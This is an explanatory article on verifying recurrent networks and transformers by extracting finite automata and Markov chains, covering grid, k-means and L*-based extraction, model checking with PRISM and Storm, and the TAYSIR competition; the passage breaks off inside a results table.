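# Verifying transformers through extracted automata: lessons from recurrent networks

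## Background: checking a network through a simpler model

Automaton extraction means building a small state machine that imitates a trained neural network, then studying the machine in place of the network. The network computes with thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave on every possible input. But an engineer can draw a ten-state machine on a page, compare it with the rule the network should have learned, and use software to answer questions about it exactly. Researchers began extracting automata from recurrent networks, an older type of network for sequences, in the early 1990s. More recently, a few groups have built probabilistic machines from transformers, the networks behind current language models, and checked those machines with software.

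Extracting an automaton from a network can reveal errors that its test scores miss. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied extraction to recurrent networks that had 100% accuracy on training and test data for simple artificial languages. They found that some of the networks had not generalised to the intended language. The method also produced strings that the networks misclassified and that were in neither data set.

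### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. A fixed function g takes the current hidden state h and the incoming symbol x and returns the next hidden state, g(h, x). Starting from an initial vector h₀, the network processes the string "abb" by computing g(g(g(h₀, a), b), b). If the task is to accept or reject strings, a second function turns the last vector into a yes or a no. The hidden state holds everything the network retains of the earlier symbols, so if two strings lead to the same vector, the network treats them identically whatever symbols follow. As Weiss and colleagues note, a recurrent network is therefore already a deterministic state machine, though it may have infinitely many states; extraction has to reduce that number.

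A transformer has no such vector to pass on. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the full construction, which is outlined here. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a vector that also encodes its position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer uses an operation called attention. For each position, it scores the other positions for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In a transformer that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the final vector at the last position. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

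Many verification tasks do not need most of this detail. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats a language model simply as a function from strings to probability distributions over tokens.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes a transformer's internal vectors as analogous to a recurrent network's hidden states, differing only in how the network computes them. That difference matters for extraction. To process the next symbol, a recurrent network needs only that symbol and its current hidden state, whereas a transformer needs the new token and information from all the earlier positions, which grows with every token. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this as the breakthrough behind attention, since the model no longer had to compress everything into a single hidden state. But it also means that no ready-made vector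 of fixed size summarizes the prefix (the text so far), so the person extracting a model has to decide what counts as a state.

### Finite automata, and when two prefixes may share a state

The simplest extracted model is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that maps each state and symbol to exactly one next state. The automaton starts in q₀, reads the string one symbol at a time, moves to the state given by δ after each symbol, and accepts the string if it finishes in a state in F.

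An automaton with two states, Even and Odd, can recognise the strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. Even is both the initial state and the only accepting one. The symbol a switches the automaton to the other state, and b leaves it where it is. On "abba" it goes from Even to Odd, stays there through both b's, and returns to Even, so it accepts.

This automaton records only whether the number of a's read so far is even or odd. The prefixes "a" and "bab" differ in length and content, yet both lead to Odd. They can share this state because, if we add the same string w to both, either both results have an even number of a's or neither does. In general, two prefixes u and v may share a state exactly when uw and vw receive the same verdict for every continuation w, including the empty one. The empty prefix and "a" fail this condition when w is empty, since the automaton should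 accept the empty prefix and reject "a".

This relation is called Nerode equivalence. The thesis *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) sets out the theorem that a finite automaton can recognise a language if and only if the relation sorts all prefixes into finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Some simple languages have infinitely many classes, such as the set of strings that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. The prefixes "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on each need a different number of b's to complete them, so each needs its own state. If a network has truly learned to count in this way, every DFA extracted from it misclassifies some string, usually a long one.

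Checking that two prefixes agree on every continuation is demanding, but comparing only their next-symbol predictions can merge prefixes that should stay separate. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so two boards with no full column allow the same seven next moves, even when a column on one of them is much closer to full. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest continuation that is legal on one and illegal on the other has four moves, and roughly 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards. A generator that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of states when the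 board has 1,000 rows.

A DFA only accepts or rejects a string, but related automata can produce numbers. A probabilistic DFA (PDFA) has a next-symbol distribution in each state, and a weighted automaton computes a number for each string by multiplying matrices.

### Markov chains and reachability

In a DFA the input selects the next state, but when a language model writes text, each token is drawn at random from the model's distribution and becomes part of the next input. A Markov chain describes this kind of random process. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, define it as a set of states, an initial state, a matrix P in which the entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, and a labelling that records which basic statements (such as "unsafe") are true in each state. Each row of the matrix sums to 1, and the probabilities for the next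 step depend only on the current state.

That last condition can hold even for a network that uses its entire prefix. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) treats each prefix as a separate state, so the current state contains the whole history. Problems arise when there are too many prefixes to keep and some have to be merged or discarded.

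The following chain is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose someone has sorted a text generator's partial replies into four states. "Start" is the moment before the first token, "neutral" covers every unfinished reply, and the two end states cover finished replies.

| From | To neutral | To safe end | To unsafe end |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| neutral | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
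| safe end | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unsafe end | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, the path from start to neutral, back to neutral, and then to the unsafe end has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0072. Infinitely many paths lead to the unsafe end, one for each number of steps the chain may spend in neutral. We want the total probability of all these paths.

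Verification tools take such questions in PCTL, a logic for statements about probabilities over paths. A basic PCTL formula combines a probability bound with a path property, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains. For example, `P<=0.01 [ F "unsafe" ]`, where F means "eventually", is true in a state if the chain starting there eventually reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.01. Replacing the bound with a question mark gives a reachability query, `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]`, for which the tool returns the probability itself.

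For the example, let x be the probability of ever reaching the unsafe end from neutral. With probability 0.8 the chain stays in neutral and faces the same x again. With probability 0.19 it ends safely and contributes nothing, and with probability 0.01 it ends unsafely. Hence

x = 0.8x + 0.01,

so 0.2x = 0.01 and x = 0.05. From the start, the probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.055.

Each step carries at most a 1% risk of moving to the unsafe end, but 5.5% of runs finish there because a run that enters neutral spends five steps there on average. The probability of an unsafe end therefore depends on how many steps are considered, which PCTL can limit with `F<=10`, meaning "within ten steps". That probability is about 0.049 within ten steps and about 0.0502 within eleven, so the property "at most 0.05" is true of this chain up to a horizon of ten steps but false at eleven and without a limit.

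### What PRISM and Storm compute

A larger chain gives one equation of this kind per state, and a probabilistic model checker's main task is to solve the whole system. The two checkers that recur in work on neural networks are PRISM, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues use for their examples, and Storm, which *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes. Both take a model and a property and report whether the property holds or what its probability is, though they may run out of time or memory first. Both are free and under active development, with PRISM 4.11 dating from October 2026 and Storm 1.13.0 from May 2026. The new Storm release can also check step-bounded properties on chains whose transition probabilities are intervals rather than exact values, which is useful when the probabilities are estimates.

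A model checker accounts for all paths, including rare ones. Sampling a few runs instead can miss unsafe endings, which happens about a third of the time with twenty runs of the example chain.

"Exactly" needs a qualification, because on large chains the tools usually approach the solution by repeated approximation. Hensel and colleagues warn that the usual stopping rule does not guarantee the requested precision. In the example, starting with x = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives 0.01, 0.018, 0.0244 and so on towards 0.05. At every stage the remaining error is four times the size of the last change, so a program that stops when the change drops below one in a million may be wrong by almost four in a million. If the chain stayed in neutral with probability 0.999, the factor would be 999. Sounder methods close in on the answer from above and below, and Storm has an `--exact` option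 that computes with fractions but takes longer to run. For most extracted models, this numerical error matters much less than whether the chain resembles the network.

### From network to verdict in six steps

Verification through an extracted model follows much the same course for recurrent networks and for transformers.

1. **State the property.** For instance, "a reply ends unsafely with probability at most 0.01", together with a rule that decides which replies are unsafe.
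2. **Choose the states.** This means deciding which prefixes to treat as the same. The four-state chain puts every unfinished reply into "neutral", and so assumes that the risk in the next step is 0.01 whatever the reply has said so far.
3. **Extract.** Run the network, record what it does, and fill in the transitions, probabilities and labels.
4. **Test the match.** Compare the model with the network on fresh inputs. The result is a measure of fidelity or, under suitable sampling, a PAC guarantee that the two rarely disagree.
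5. **Run the checker.** It returns 0.055, and the property fails.
6. **Carry the verdict back.** The figure 0.055 belongs to the chain. To say anything definite about the network one needs a bound on how far the two can differ.

The checker's calculation covers only the fifth step. Even a correct calculation can mislead about the system in use, because the model may not match the network, the labels may not capture the property, or users may supply different inputs from those studied.

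The extracted model may not match the network, a familiar problem in all model checking. In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a model-checking course, Katoen (2007) says that verification is "only as good as the model of the system" and recommends testing the real system as well. Even a small error in the model can change the answer substantially. Suppose the true probability of moving from neutral to the unsafe end is 0.02 and the extracted chain has 0.01, with the safe end making up the difference. The true answer is then 0.10, nearly double the reported 0.055, even though the single-step predictions differ by only one percentage point.

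Labels can be wrong even when the simpler model copies the network perfectly. Gross and colleagues' tool requires the user to supply a measure that turns each text into a number, and one of their examples measures bias by counting male and female terms. A text can be biased without containing any of these terms. The checker would then correctly report a zero probability that the terms appear, but this is not the probability of bias. Spieker and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with a network that writes molecules as strings of characters. A structurally complete string was not always a chemically valid molecule, so they used an external chemistry check to supply the missing label.

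A chain unrolled from one prompt describes the network's behaviour only on that prompt, and Gross and colleagues found that replacing a word with a synonym could change the results significantly. One system that Spieker and colleagues checked plans the manufacture of parts from six listed features, which allow 7,840 different parts. They could build a separate chain for every part in the test set and report the share of parts that met the requirement. Nobody can list every prompt a public chatbot might receive, so a figure for the chatbot depends on which prompts the tester chose and how closely they resemble what people type.

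## Extracting an automaton by dividing up the hidden states

Choosing the states of an automaton extracted from a recurrent network means deciding which hidden states to treat as the same. The earliest methods merged hidden states that lay close together. Jacobsson's 2006 thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, traces this idea to work published between 1989 and 1991. Researchers trained small networks on strings from a known automaton and found that the hidden states often formed clusters resembling the automaton's states. The clusters did not show how the network moved between them. In 1991, Giles and colleagues introduced a method that also extracted these transitions, and it was still the most widely used when Jacobsson surveyed the field.

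### Cutting the hidden state into a grid

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the method in full. Their networks had N hidden units, each with a value between 0 and 1, so a hidden state was a point in an N-dimensional cube. One unit also served as the output, and the network accepted a string if that unit's value was above 0.5 after the last symbol. The extraction works as follows.

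1. Cut the range of every unit into q equal intervals, which divides the cube into q^N cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the initial hidden state and make it the automaton's initial state.
3. From that hidden state, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet in turn and note the cell in which the new hidden state falls.
4. If the cell is new, create a state for it. The hidden state that first reached the cell becomes its representative and decides whether the new state accepts or rejects. If the search has been in the cell before, only add the transition.
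5. Do the same from each new representative, taking shorter strings before longer ones (a breadth-first search), until every state has a transition for every symbol.
6. Minimise the result with a standard algorithm, which merges states that no continuation can tell apart.

In their worked example, a network with two units and q = 3 has nine cells, and the search reaches six of them. The resulting six-state automaton accepts exactly the strings that do not contain 000. Minimisation reduces it to four states. Three of these count the consecutive 0s just read, and the fourth is for strings that already contain 000.

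If q is too small, cells merge hidden states that should stay separate, and if it is too large, the automaton becomes larger than necessary. Omlin and Giles tried q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and took the first value whose automaton classified every training string correctly. They tested this rule on 25 networks with eight hidden units each, all trained on the same 1,000 strings from a random ten-state DFA. On new strings of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average. The automata chosen by the rule misclassified 0.02%, while those from other values of q that also fitted the training data misclassified 4.41%.

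This result is excellent if the goal is to recover the language, but worrying if the goal is to verify the network, because two classifiers with error rates of 4.59% and 0.02% must disagree on at least 4.57% of the strings. The rule for choosing q compares the automaton with the training labels, not with the network. Jacobsson found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy on the task.

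### Clustering with k-means

A grid divides the space without regard to where the hidden states lie. In 1993 Zeng, Goodman and Smyth used k-means clustering instead. This algorithm places K centres among a sample of points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The number of clusters is K, regardless of how many hidden units the network has.

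Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested a version of this method. They recorded the hidden states of a network as it read test strings, clustered them, and counted how often each symbol led from one cluster to another. When a symbol led from one cluster to several, they kept only the most frequent transition. They then minimised the automaton.

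Such conflicts are a sign that K is too small. Suppose a symbol leads from cluster S1 to S3 and from S2 to S4. If k-means has too few centres and merges S1 and S2, the same symbol appears to lead sometimes to S3 and sometimes to S4, although the network is deterministic. Too large a K takes more computing time but does less harm, because minimisation removes the duplicate states.

Wang and colleagues used the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that have served as a benchmark since the 1980s. For each grammar they trained ten networks and extracted an automaton from each network with every K from 3 to 15, which made 130 extractions per grammar. On average, 75% of these gave a fully correct automaton. The rate was 100% for the simplest language (strings of 1s only) and 50% for one in which an even run of 0s must follow every odd run of 1s. Many of the failures came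 from values of K that were too small, since some of the automata needed five to seven states.

The language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s was harder to learn, perhaps because changing any one symbol of a valid string makes it invalid. The network needed about 800 passes through the training data, compared with 40 for two of the other grammars. The correct automaton appeared only after the network had stopped making mistakes.

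For the language that forbids 000, the network after 70 passes was perfect on strings of up to 15 symbols but classified fewer than 1% of 200-symbol strings correctly. The automaton extracted from it classified all the 200-symbol strings correctly. Nearly every random string of that length contains 000, so the network was accepting strings that it should have rejected. A model checker would correctly confirm that the automaton rejects every string containing 000, but the network does not.

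These networks were second-order, meaning that each input symbol in effect has its own matrix of weights for updating the hidden state, much as each symbol in a DFA has its own column of transitions. Extraction was also applied to simpler, first-order networks. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained such networks on short strings and found that they often classified strings of up to 1,000 symbols perfectly and emulated finite automata. But *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) tested several widely used architectures on the Tomita grammars and found that, for most of them, extraction worked less well as the grammar became more complex. On the most complex grammars, several of the more complicated architectures failed.

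This evidence is narrow. Most of the work Jacobsson surveyed used small networks and regular languages with two symbols. He also counted eight ways of dividing up the hidden states and found no study that compared them.

### Why a fixed partition cannot correct itself

Weiss and colleagues point out that the grid and k-means methods both fix the partition before extraction begins, and that neither detects a cell that is too coarse. Two strings may lead to hidden states in the same cell even though the network would accept one and reject the other after the same continuation. If this happens, the grid search keeps whichever hidden state it met first and never runs the network onward from the other, so the automaton doesn't show the mistake. In the k-means version of Wang and colleagues, the mistake may appear as a conflicting transition, which the majority rule then deletes.

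Even the accept and reject labels can be wrong. With q = 3, the middle interval of the output unit runs from one third to two thirds and so contains the 0.5 threshold. A cell in that interval can contain both accepting and rejecting hidden states, and all of them get the label of the first.

The user can only start again with another q or K and pick the best result. A larger q also does not always divide the old cells further. For example, going from q = 2 to q = 3 removes the cut at 0.5, so 0.45 and 0.55 now fall in the same interval instead of different ones.

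The alternative is to start with a coarse partition and split a cell only when its hidden states turn out to behave differently. Jacobsson's own algorithm, CrySSMEx, works this way. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, applies it to a network trained on a language prediction task. Weiss and colleagues also refine their partition as they go, using queries to the network described in the next section.

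### State explosion

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Omlin and Giles used eight units, which give 2⁸ = 256 cells at q = 2 and 10⁸ = 100 million at q = 10, the finest division they tried. Fifty units give 2⁵⁰ cells at q = 2, or about 10¹⁵. A program that visited a million cells per second would need almost 36 years to visit them all.

The search visits only cells that the network's hidden states reach, which may be very few in a small network. With more units, even a tight cluster of hidden states is likely to straddle some of the cuts. A cluster that straddles the cut in ten of the fifty dimensions can occupy up to 1,024 cells that all represent the same automaton state. Minimisation would merge them, but only after the search has finished.

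In 2018, Weiss and colleagues tried the grid method with q = 2 on gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, a type in wide use by then, which they had trained on random languages with ten-state automata. After 1,000 seconds, the search had not produced a complete automaton for these networks. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, but they covered almost none of the length-1,000 strings, because nearly every string needed a missing transition. Even small gaps can cause this. If each step had a 1% chance of needing a missing transition, only about one string in 23,000 would get through 1,000 steps.

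The partial automata often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time on the strings they covered. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the grid may be fine enough to describe the network well, or so fine that almost every hidden state the search met had its own cell. In the second case, the automaton has merged nothing and only records the network's answers on the strings the search tried. It agrees with the network on those strings by construction, so the agreement is no evidence about other strings. The size of the automata fits this second explanation. These languages used a three-letter alphabet, which gives 88,573 strings of up to ten letters, so a search that merged nothing would pass 60,000 states before it finished the strings of length ten.

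K-means avoids the explosion, but it did badly on two harder tasks. The first was recognising the language of balanced parentheses mixed with ordinary letters, on which Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU network and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. With up to 100 clusters, the best automata came close to the language down to three levels of nesting and accepted some unbalanced strings. Query-based extraction reached eight levels on the same networks. On the second task, recognising simple e-mail addresses, k-means produced an automaton that rejects every string, although half of the training strings were valid addresses and the network accepted all of those.

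K-means may not be the only cause of the second failure. The e-mail network had learned something much more complicated than the intended rule, and it accepted strings such as "25.net". Weiss and colleagues' own method also failed to produce a representative automaton for this network within 400 seconds. Its 134-state attempt did little better than chance on the training strings.

### Kolen's objection

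Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that for some networks, no choice of cells will overcome all of these difficulties. In a continuous system, small differences can grow, so two nearby hidden states need not agree on every continuation.

One of Kolen's examples has a single number x as its state. At each step the system replaces x with 4x(1 − x), and it outputs A if x is below 0.5 and B if it is above. Runs starting from 0.300 and 0.301 give the same outputs for seven steps, but at the eighth their values are about 0.45 and 0.72, so one outputs A and the other B. Using smaller cells only delays this split. Kolen showed the same effect in a network with three hidden units, which he started from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network's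 hidden states move. An automaton built from cells therefore seems to choose its next state at random, although the network is deterministic.

His second argument concerns an observer who looks at a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. In the record, each run of r's is followed by a run of l's, and their lengths differ by at most one. The records from wheels of every speed form a language that, like equal runs of a's and b's, requires unlimited counting, so no finite automaton can recognise it. A machine with a stack for memory can, but not if the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two. The wheels are the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the complexity comes from how they are observed.

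I find the growth of small differences the more damaging of the two arguments for extraction.

For a wheel turning at one fixed speed, the runs take at most three forms. The unlimited counting therefore comes from pooling wheels of every speed, whereas extraction deals with one network at a time. Jacobsson adds that the example samples continuous motion at intervals, while a recurrent network already operates in steps.

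Kolen acknowledged that his objections do not apply to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. That engineer need not care whether the two behave alike. In verification it does matter, because the network stays in use.

### Replies to Kolen

Wang and colleagues replied with an experiment in which the ten networks they trained per grammar had different random initial hidden states. With K large enough, the extracted automata hardly varied in accuracy. This addresses a narrower worry than Kolen's, which was about neighbouring hidden states inside one trained network. Wang and colleagues varied the initial state before training, so training could adapt each network to its own initial state.

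Casey gave a theoretical reply in 1996. According to Jacobsson, Casey proved that if a network robustly models a finite automaton, extraction can in principle recover that automaton. However, the person doing the extraction usually does not know whether the network meets this condition. In 1997, Blair and Pollack suggested a practical way to check, by making the grid finer and finer and watching the number of states. If the number keeps growing, the network is probably not behaving as a finite automaton. This check works only if the extractions finish, and on a large network they may not.

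Other researchers changed the networks. Zeng and colleagues replaced each hidden unit's smooth response with a step function when the network was classifying strings, so that only finitely many hidden states were possible. Das and Mozer built clustering into training with their system DOLCE, which treats each hidden state as one of a finite set of true states with noise added, and learns to recover the true one. Omlin and Giles set the weights directly in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). They attributed trained networks' errors on long strings to unstable internal states, and proved that second-order networks can be constructed to encode a given automaton stably.

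In networks of this kind the cells correspond to something real, so Kolen's objection mostly doesn't apply. But the designer has to arrange this before or during training, so it doesn't help someone who must verify an ordinary network that already exists.

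## Extracting an automaton by querying the network

Weiss and colleagues avoid fixing the partition in advance by querying the network during extraction. Their method builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language, meaning one that some DFA recognises. L* needs a teacher that can determine whether a given string belongs to the language (a membership query) and whether a complete automaton, the hypothesis, is correct (an equivalence query). If the hypothesis is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis misclassifies.

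### How L* works

In the earlier example, the language is the set of strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's. L* keeps the teacher's answers in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. An entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language, and 0 if not. At first the table has one column, for the empty string ε, and one prefix that represents a state, also ε.

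L* fills in the row for the empty string, ε, and the rows for its one-symbol extensions, a and b. The empty string contains no a's, so its entry is 1. The entry for b is also 1, so b can lead back to the same state. The entry for a is 0, which matches no existing state, so L* adds a second state for a and queries aa and ab. Their entries are 1 and 0, which match the two existing states. Every extension now matches a state, so the table is closed.

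| Prefix | Entry under ε | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | the initial state, Even, which accepts |
| a | 0 | the state Odd, which rejects; a leads from Even to Odd |
| b | 1 | b leads from Even to Even |
| aa | 1 | a leads from Odd to Even |
| ab | 0 | b leads from Odd to Odd |

After five membership queries, L* proposes this two-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

Counterexamples matter when the first hypothesis has too few states. Suppose the language contains the strings whose number of a's is a multiple of three. The same five queries return 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The table is closed with two states, and the hypothesis rejects every string that contains an a. The teacher returns the counterexample aaa. The hypothesis puts a and aa in the same state, but appending a to each gives aa, which is not in the language, and aaa, which is. L* therefore adds a column for the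 suffix a. The rows for a and aa now differ, so aa becomes a third state, and the next hypothesis is correct.

If two prefixes have different rows, some continuation separates them, so by Nerode equivalence they cannot share a state. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes L* as building up this equivalence relation step by step. The hypothesis never has more states than the smallest correct automaton, and each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* terminates on any regular language. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof of Angluin's original algorithm, so any weakness in the extraction comes from the teacher.

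### Using a second model to answer equivalence queries

We can answer any membership query by running the trained network on the string and reading off the result. Equivalence queries are harder. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, note that deciding whether a recurrent network and a DFA agree on all strings is impossible in general. Testing random strings may turn up a counterexample, but this takes a long time when the two already agree on most strings.

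Weiss and colleagues instead use a second, rougher model of the network. It partitions the hidden states into cells, as the grid method does, but starts with a single cell that covers them all. When L* proposes a hypothesis, the program explores the cells and the hypothesis in parallel by feeding the same symbols to the network and the hypothesis, taking shorter strings first. For each new cell, it records the hypothesis's current state. Two kinds of conflict can arise.

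- **The network and the hypothesis classify a string differently.** The string is a counterexample, and the program returns it to L*.
- **One cell corresponds to two different states of the hypothesis.** Say the strings u and v lead to the same cell but to different states. L* only proposes minimal automata, so some continuation s separates these states, and the hypothesis gives us and vs different verdicts. The partition gives them the same verdict, so at least one of the two models is wrong. The program runs the network on both strings to find out which. If the hypothesis has misclassified either string, that string is a counterexample. If the hypothesis is right about both, the cell is too coarse, and the program splits it and restarts the exploration.

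Suppose that, for the network that checks for an even number of a's, L* has proposed the correct automaton while the partition still has one cell. The empty string ε and the string a lead to the same cell, but the automaton puts them in different states, Even and Odd, which the empty continuation separates. The network accepts ε and rejects a, just as the hypothesis does, so the program splits the cell.

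To make the split, the method trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The boundary, which may be curved, separates the new hidden state from those that reached the cell earlier. Each split adds exactly one cell, however many units the network has, so the method avoids the state explosion of the grid. Training these classifiers can be slow, so Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep the general scheme but divide the space with flat boundaries (hyperplanes). They also try using k-means to create the starting partition.

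The program accepts the hypothesis when an exploration finishes without a conflict. If time runs out first, it returns the latest hypothesis.

### What the method guarantees

Every counterexample is real, because the program checks it on the network before returning it. As a result, for any two states of the extracted automaton, there are specific strings on which the network behaves differently. Unlike a badly chosen grid, this method therefore cannot add complexity that the network does not have.

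Acceptance carries no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the network accepts strings with a multiple of three a's, and the two-state hypothesis rejects every string containing an a. If the hidden states after a and aa are in the same cell, the search finds no conflict, because the network and the hypothesis reject both strings. It then continues only from a, never tests aaa, and accepts a wrong automaton.

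Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against stopping too early. The user supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and the program checks every hypothesis against both. The first split also divides the space much more aggressively than later ones, cutting it along the ten dimensions in which the hidden states differ most, into as many as 1,024 cells. Even so, one extraction ended with a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. Judging by the averages they report, this automaton agreed with the network on only about 80% of strings.

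### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU network on each of the seven Tomita grammars, and their method recovered the target language from each network in under two seconds. They then tried the random ten-state languages on which the grid search had failed to finish. With a limit of 30 seconds, eight of the nine automata extracted from GRU networks had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. The automata agreed with their networks on about 99.9% of strings of length 1,000. Extraction worked less well on the largest LSTM networks, which had a hidden size of 500, when they were trained on ten-state languages. All three extractions ran out of time, and agreement averaged about 93%.

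The method recovered the target exactly for 36 of the 54 random languages, which had five or ten states and three or five letters.

No DFA recognises balanced parentheses at every depth, so each L* hypothesis was correct only down to some depth. The next counterexample was a string nested one level deeper, first (()), then ((())), and so on. For the GRU network, the program found each of these within about 11 seconds. L* reached eight levels on both the GRU and the LSTM with these counterexamples, but when it used random strings instead, it reached only two levels on the GRU and three on the LSTM in 400 seconds.

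Near the end of the GRU run, the program returned an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. The search finds such errors as a by-product. A counterexample is a string that the hypothesis and the network classify differently, and checking it against the intended rule shows which of them is wrong.

The e-mail network had scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet the program took 1.6 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the one the user had supplied.

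Another LSTM network learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the intended automaton. After another 85 seconds, the program found "aca11", which the network accepts although the string contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. With a one-minute limit, an engineer would have received the intended automaton without learning that the network behaves differently.

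### When the hypothesis keeps growing

Once the program had found such mistakes, the hypothesis usually grew until time ran out. It reached 118 states for the digit network and 441 for a GRU network trained on simple lists in the JSON data format, although six states are enough for the intended list rule. Both automata agreed with their networks on every training string and on at least 99.9% of random strings. For the e-mail network, L* proposed its 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, and the next refinement timed out.

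Because the network's answers fill the table and every state has a different row, no DFA with fewer than 441 states can match the list network. If an engineer expected a small language and the hypothesis keeps growing, the network has not learned that language, and running the extraction longer will not shrink the result. Stopping to read the counterexamples is more useful, because they show whether the growth comes from errors or, as with balanced parentheses, from a target that no finite automaton can capture.

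The number of states is a poor guide to how well the automaton imitates the network. An automaton with 118 states imitated the network almost perfectly, while one with 134 states did little better than chance.

### Testing without looking inside

Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, shows that a small accepted automaton is often not evidence of a sound network, even if a growing hypothesis is evidence of a problem. The thesis treats the network as a black box, without relying on its hidden states, and uses the current hypothesis to design tests. Each test returns to a state that L* has already identified and tries new continuations from there.

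Muškardin trained recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars to 100% accuracy on training and validation data, then ran L* on each network for up to 500 seconds with three ways of answering equivalence queries: the method of Weiss and colleagues, random sampling, and tests guided by the hypothesis. The extracted automata had the following numbers of states.

| Tomita grammar | Weiss and colleagues | Random sampling | Guided tests |
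|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

The guided tests exposed errors in every network except the fourth. For the third grammar, the five-state automaton correctly describes the language, and several earlier studies had extracted it from their networks and stopped there. In a separate run on this grammar, random sampling needed 33,929 tests to show that this automaton did not describe the network, while guided testing needed 1,428. The next six counterexamples each took at most 124 guided tests, because a larger hypothesis gives the tests more places to start from. By the tenth round, the hypothesis had 431 states.

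Muškardin treats the largest automaton as the most accurate. The counterexamples prove the smaller ones wrong, but the e-mail network shows that a larger automaton may still be a poor copy of the network. How much the errors matter also depends on the strings the network will process in use. These networks were very accurate on strings no longer than those they had trained on.

### The TAYSIR competition

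Methods that need only the network's answers can be applied to both transformers and recurrent networks. The TAYSIR competition, held in spring 2023, tried them on both. In *TAYSIR Competition*, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe training more than 10,000 networks and selecting 21 for the contest. Eleven classified strings and ten were language models, and each group contained one transformer. Participants received the networks and some validation data and had to submit simpler models that imitated the networks. Half of the score depended on a model's error, measured against the network's output rather than the true labels, and the other half on its memory use and running time. Seven teams submitted models.

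Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won, and they described their method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023). They used guided testing with L* and with KV, a related algorithm that is easy to stop early because it adds one state per round. For the language models, they rounded the output probabilities and learned Moore machines. Their results on the eleven classifiers were as follows.

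| Task | Training data | States | Error against the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | artificial regular language | 7,708 | 7.5% |
| 2 to 5 | artificial regular languages | 8, 9, 5 and 5 | 0 |
| 6 | artificial regular language | 18 | 0.002% |
| 7 (transformer) | artificial regular language | 2 | 0 |
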